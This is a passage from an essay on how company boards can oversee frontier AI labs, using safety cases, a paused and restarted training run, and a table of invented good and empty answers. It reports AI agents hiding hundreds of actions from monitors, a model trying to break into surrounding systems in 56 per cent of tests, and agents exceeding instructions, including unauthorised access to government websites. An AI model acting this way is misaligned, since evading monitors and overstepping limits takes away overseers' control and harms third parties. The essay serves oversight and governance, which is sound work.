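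Laboratories can also disagree about whether a pause is necessary. In August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A board could accept that argument only if it knew which safeguards were already working.

### Safety cases and their assumptions

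A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and oil platforms, and OpenAI now writes them for its models. A good safety case lets a reader see which claims its conclusion depends on.

At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will test four claims, which concern whether training rewarded models for subverting human control, whether strong tests can provoke them to try, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The third claim depends on the fourth. Months without an alert are good evidence that models have not tried if monitors would catch nearly every attempt, but much weaker evidence if agents can hide hundreds of actions, as METR and Redwood found. A director can notice this connection without knowing how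 the monitors work.

Safety cases can also become paperwork that nobody expects to change the decision. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the main dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. A laboratory that has released many models without a disaster could easily make the same assumption about the next one.

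### An illustration: restarting a paused training run

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training. The pause lasted two weeks for its latest models intended for release and longer for its largest planned run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August, after the company put new safety and security requirements in place. Neither account mentions the board's safety committee.

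Suppose a director with no technical training had to approve the restart. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a useful answer about control should contain a named person, a date, a number and a stop that someone has used or tested. The invented questions and answers below show what that standard would mean in practice.

| Question | A good answer | An empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did we require before restarting, and when did we write it down? | "These nine tests, with these pass marks. The head of security signed them on 3 August, before we had results." | "We have raised the bar significantly." |
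| How many times did we run the test that the model passed? | "It made no attempt to cheat in 2,000 runs. In 40 of them it wrote that it suspected a test." | "It did extremely well." |
| Do these results describe the model we are about to train? | "No, they describe the current one. We will repeat the tests every week and stop if it fails." | "The new model builds on the same safety work." |
| What can our monitors miss? | "Outsiders found these holes. We have closed four, and they have retested two." | "We have several layers of protection." |
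| Who can stop the run at three in the morning? | "The duty engineer, without asking anyone. In last week's drill it took 11 minutes." | "Every team has the authority to raise concerns." |
| Who wanted to wait, and why? | "The monitoring team wanted two more weeks to cover one system. We have kept that system out of the run." | "Everyone is comfortable with the decision." |

Answering the question about the number of tests takes only simple arithmetic. If a model passes every test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of tests, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 100 passed tests, that limit is 3 per cent, or about 36 of the roughly 1,200 agents that took part in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. After 2,000, it falls to 0.15 per cent, or about two agents. Both limits hold only if the model behaves in real use as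 it does in tests.

OpenAI has published some of what a director would need. It built a test around the kind of cheating that led to the July attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of these tests, while Astra never tried. OpenAI does not say how many tests it ran. More importantly, the run it restarted was for future versions of Astra, so the existing model's good result was only indirect evidence about them.

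The company's rule for alarms is closer to a good answer. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Unlike the responders' advice in June, this makes stopping the default when nobody is sure. A director could still ask what an agent might do during those 30 minutes. In July the agents carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, or a few hundred an hour.

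The question about monitors would probably have revealed the most. METR and Redwood had finished their review on 11 August, more than two weeks before the restart, but the public did not learn of the flaws until 22 October. A director who asked in August could have learned of the flaws in time to require a retest. If staff could not say whether the fixes worked, the director could have treated that as a reason to wait, much as Clark Clifford did in 1968.

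About four weeks after the restart, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, the company had just disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The second pause could mean that the August restart was a mistake or that the new safeguards were working. The directors could have told which if they had agreed in advance what should trigger another stop.

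### What closer oversight costs

Oversight slows work down and uses resources. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored activity, and says that stronger security has brought "great cost and delays". Delay is usually less dangerous for a laboratory than for an army under attack, which can lose a battle by waiting. The stronger objection to oversight is that a less careful competitor may take the lead. That would justify faster reviews, or the same rules for every company, more than skipping reviews.

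Leaks are also a danger. AI companies worry that evaluators could take their methods to rivals, and details of a security flaw could help an attacker. In the summer review, OpenAI accompanied METR and Redwood on site and gave them devices that never left the building. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models even from METR. These precautions seem sensible because they protect specific secrets. Limiting which employees an evaluator can meet is harder to defend, since it also hides problems that management doesn't know about.

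Outside testing can cause incidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had acted beyond the intended limits of tests during evaluations by two external partners. An evaluator that removes a model's safeguards to measure its abilities therefore needs security as strong as the laboratory's.

False assurance worries me less than it would if evaluators stayed silent about their limits.
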